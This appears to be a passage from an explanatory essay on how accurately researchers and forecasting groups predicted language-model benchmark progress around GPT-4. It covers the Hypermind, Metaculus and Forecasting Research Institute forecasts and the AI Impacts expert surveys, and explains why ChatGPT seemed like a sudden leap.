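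The method works only on problems that every model solves at least once, given enough attempts. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. Its chart shows only the third-easiest group, where GPT-4 came very close to the prediction. OpenAI reports that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It gives no figures for those five groups and does not explain the shortfall on the easiest one.

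The formula predicts the geometric mean of a model's pass rates on individual problems, not the average pass rate that people usually quote. A model that passes each of two problems half the time has an average pass rate of 50%, and so does a model that passes one 99% of the time and the other 1%, but their geometric means are 50% and about 10%. OpenAI's success on HumanEval is therefore good evidence that its training behaved regularly, but it isn't a forecast of GPT-4's 67%. OpenAI also published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it had made others that failed.

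The Hindsight Neglect task shows how an extrapolation can go wrong. The task is to say whether someone made the right decision about a bet, given its terms and outcome. Someone who pays $50 for a 10% chance of winning $100 has made a bad decision even if they win. In the solved examples in the prompt, good bets always turn out well and bad ones badly, so a model can wrongly learn to judge by the outcome. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones. Extending that trend would have meant predicting that GPT-4 would do worst, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend, and cited the result as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

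### Why a predicted loss doesn't predict an exam score

Loss is an average over every token in a text. Only a few of those tokens depend on knowing contract law or chemistry, and many more depend on grammar, common phrases or the topic of the previous sentence. A small fall in loss could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or much better guesses in a few places, and the average doesn't show which. In addition, OpenAI's prediction was for code, which is very different from the bar exam.

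One could instead try to learn how exam scores depend on loss, but this requires models that already do better than guessing. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was trained with about 1/1,000 of GPT-4's estimated compute and did barely better than guessing on MMLU. Forecasters could learn almost nothing from models of that size about how steeply scores would rise later. This is why the dispute over emergent abilities matters for forecasting. Du and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, so even someone who could predict loss perfectly couldn't have used it to predict scores before seeing a model cross that threshold.

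Experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) suggest a partial remedy. When they first trained every model on the format of a test, smaller models also began to score above chance, and apparent cases of emergence gradually disappeared. A developer could train its small models in the same way and extrapolate from their above-chance scores. The forecast would then apply to a large model that had also been trained on the format. It would also have to allow for prompting and RLHF, which affected some of GPT-4's scores but don't appear in the loss curve.

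### The forecasts of 2021

The best record of what outsiders expected comes from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley whose group had helped create MATH and MMLU. In August 2021 he commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, to forecast the best results on four benchmarks. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results.

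| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising pictures altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they had thought 90% likely to contain the answer. The forecasters expected too much on the altered pictures, so they weren't simply pessimistic about everything.

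Google's Minerva set the MATH record on the day the forecast came due. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Because records move in jumps, a forecast for a single date can miss badly because of a small difference in timing. But the longer forecasts were also too low. The Hypermind forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva's result came about three years earlier than they expected.

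Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless. They earned only about $20 per question on average, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought a wider range might have included the MMLU result (he put the chance at 40% for his own forecast), but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without such limits. Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of what that group expected for 2026.

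Machine learning researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt at first found the Hypermind forecast of over 50% by 2025 surprisingly high. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do.

A reader of Steinhardt's post argued that the forecasters should have been less certain. In mid-2021 there were only a couple of published results on MATH, none from models prompted to write out their reasoning. On LAMBADA, an older language test, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. The reader admitted to having the benefit of hindsight, but the criticism is sound. Scores on new benchmarks often rise quickly, and the gain on MATH came largely from better training text and voting, which nobody could have predicted from a trend in model size.

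### Forecasts for the year of GPT-4

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. GPT-4 was about a month from finishing training, and almost nobody outside OpenAI knew how good it was. His review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether outsiders predicted GPT-4's capabilities.

When the forecasts came due, GPT-4 held the MMLU record with 86.4%. That was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so he had given a one-in-three chance to a higher score. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, had expected slightly faster progress than he did and was if anything closer. On MATH, the record was 69.6%, set by a version of GPT-4 with extra mathematical training, which was at his 41st percentile. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* lists a median forecast of 76.3%, so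 after Minerva the crowd expected too much progress instead of too little.

Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated progress on MMLU. Their median forecast that summer was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that using Minerva for the scientific questions and Chinchilla for the rest would score 74.2%. Another forecaster suspected that Hypermind's display of the current record had pulled poorly informed participants' forecasts towards it. He had not forecast MMLU himself because he had learned GPT-4's result many months before it became public.

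Steinhardt had also published his reasons, which makes his forecast more convincing than a correct number alone would be. For MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger general models, but he slightly underestimated how much they would help. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text. He acknowledged that two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill.

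Later accounts often oversimplify this record. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, says that forecasters again underestimated progress in the follow-up for 2023. The Hypermind forecasters did underestimate it on MMLU, but Steinhardt and Metaculus did not on MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is more careful, and rates Metaculus and Steinhardt as the best calibrated and the Hypermind forecasters as the worst.

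The MMLU record also shows why surprise is a poor measure of progress. The record rose by 18.6 points from UnifiedQA's 48.9% in 2020 to 67.5% in June 2022, then by almost the same amount, 18.9 points, to GPT-4's 86.4% a year later. Hypermind's forecasters missed both gains, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters, who had seen the 2021 forecasts fail, had a range wide and high enough to include GPT-4's score. They had come to expect faster progress, so a gain of the same size surprised them less.

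### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics. They submitted their last forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out, after GPT-4 had finished training.

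In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
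| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These probabilities don't apply to GPT-4 alone, because the benchmark questions were about 2024, and models released after GPT-4 contributed to the mathematics results. The four mistakes are also related, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would tend to get all of them wrong.

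The superforecasters' predictions were too low partly because they had not anticipated Minerva. In the tournament's opening stage, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, though Minerva had just reached 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts, but not enough. The experts may have done better merely because they had heard about Minerva in time.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so their low AI forecasts didn't come from general doubt about new technology.

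More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified they expected 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low, and they expected AI companies to earn about half as much as they did. The survey suggests that people who follow the field closely can often predict a benchmark score a year ahead, once several years of results are available. It doesn't show that forecasters in general had improved, because most participants already believed that AI was advancing quickly, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

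### Expert surveys before and after GPT-4

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine learning researchers four times about a more distant event, the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and asks when it will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The results of the latest round, from December 2024, appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, lists the year by which respondents to each round expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

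| Survey | Year of a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| Mid-2022 | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The expected date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and text-to-image generators. It then moved by 12 years in the 14 months that included ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by another five in the next 14 months. These surveys alone would suggest that nearly everything important happened after mid-2022.

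The AI Impacts surveys are weak evidence of how much researchers' forecasts changed between 2022 and 2023. Most of the questions stayed the same, but the 2023 survey invited people from six publication venues instead of two, and the number of respondents rose from about 700 to 2,778. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2024 survey, the date by which machines would be able to take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, although the two sound much alike. Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids this problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which describes the 2023 survey, reports earlier dates on both questions than in 2022, so the shift is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

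Those most likely to know about unreleased models were probably also underrepresented. Portfolio reports that only 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 responded, and that the organisers thought the survey included too few people from the leading AI companies, which had begun to publish less. The 2023 survey came after both ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it can't show which of them changed people's minds.

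Researchers' forecasts of nearer milestones haven't always been too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares earlier AI Impacts forecasts with what had happened since. The median respondent expected machines to be able to group unfamiliar objects into classes by mid-2020, and the article's author judged that they could do so in 2021. Respondents also expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, but he judged that it could not yet do so. He described such grading as hard and subjective.

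### Several steps felt as one

Most people had never knowingly used a language model before ChatGPT. Developers could use GPT-3 from 2020, Codex from 2021, and InstructGPT and the first GPT-3.5 model from early 2022, but these were products for programmers and companies. ChatGPT was free, ran in a web browser and answered ordinary questions without needing solved examples in the prompt.

MMLU scores give a rough idea of how this compressed the progress users saw. Someone who tried GPT-3 when it was new, lost interest, and came back for ChatGPT would have seen the whole 42.5-point gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 arrive in the three and a half months between the end of November 2022 and the middle of March 2023, though it had taken OpenAI nearly three years. About 60% of that gain had come before GPT-4. A developer who had been using GPT-3.5 since the spring of 2022 would have noticed a more convenient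 product in November and a 16-point gain in March.

This comparison leaves out the gain in following instructions, which OpenAI had made with InstructGPT ten months before ChatGPT. People who had never used a language model had no earlier version to compare ChatGPT with, so they saw all the progress since 2018 at once.

The timing can help explain why the public, and perhaps many researchers in other parts of the field, remember a sudden leap in the winter of 2022 to 2023. This explanation is hard to test directly, because everyone who formed an opinion of GPT-4 had also lived through the excitement over ChatGPT. Many of them had used only GPT-3.5, which still ran the free version of ChatGPT when GPT-4 was available there only to paying subscribers.
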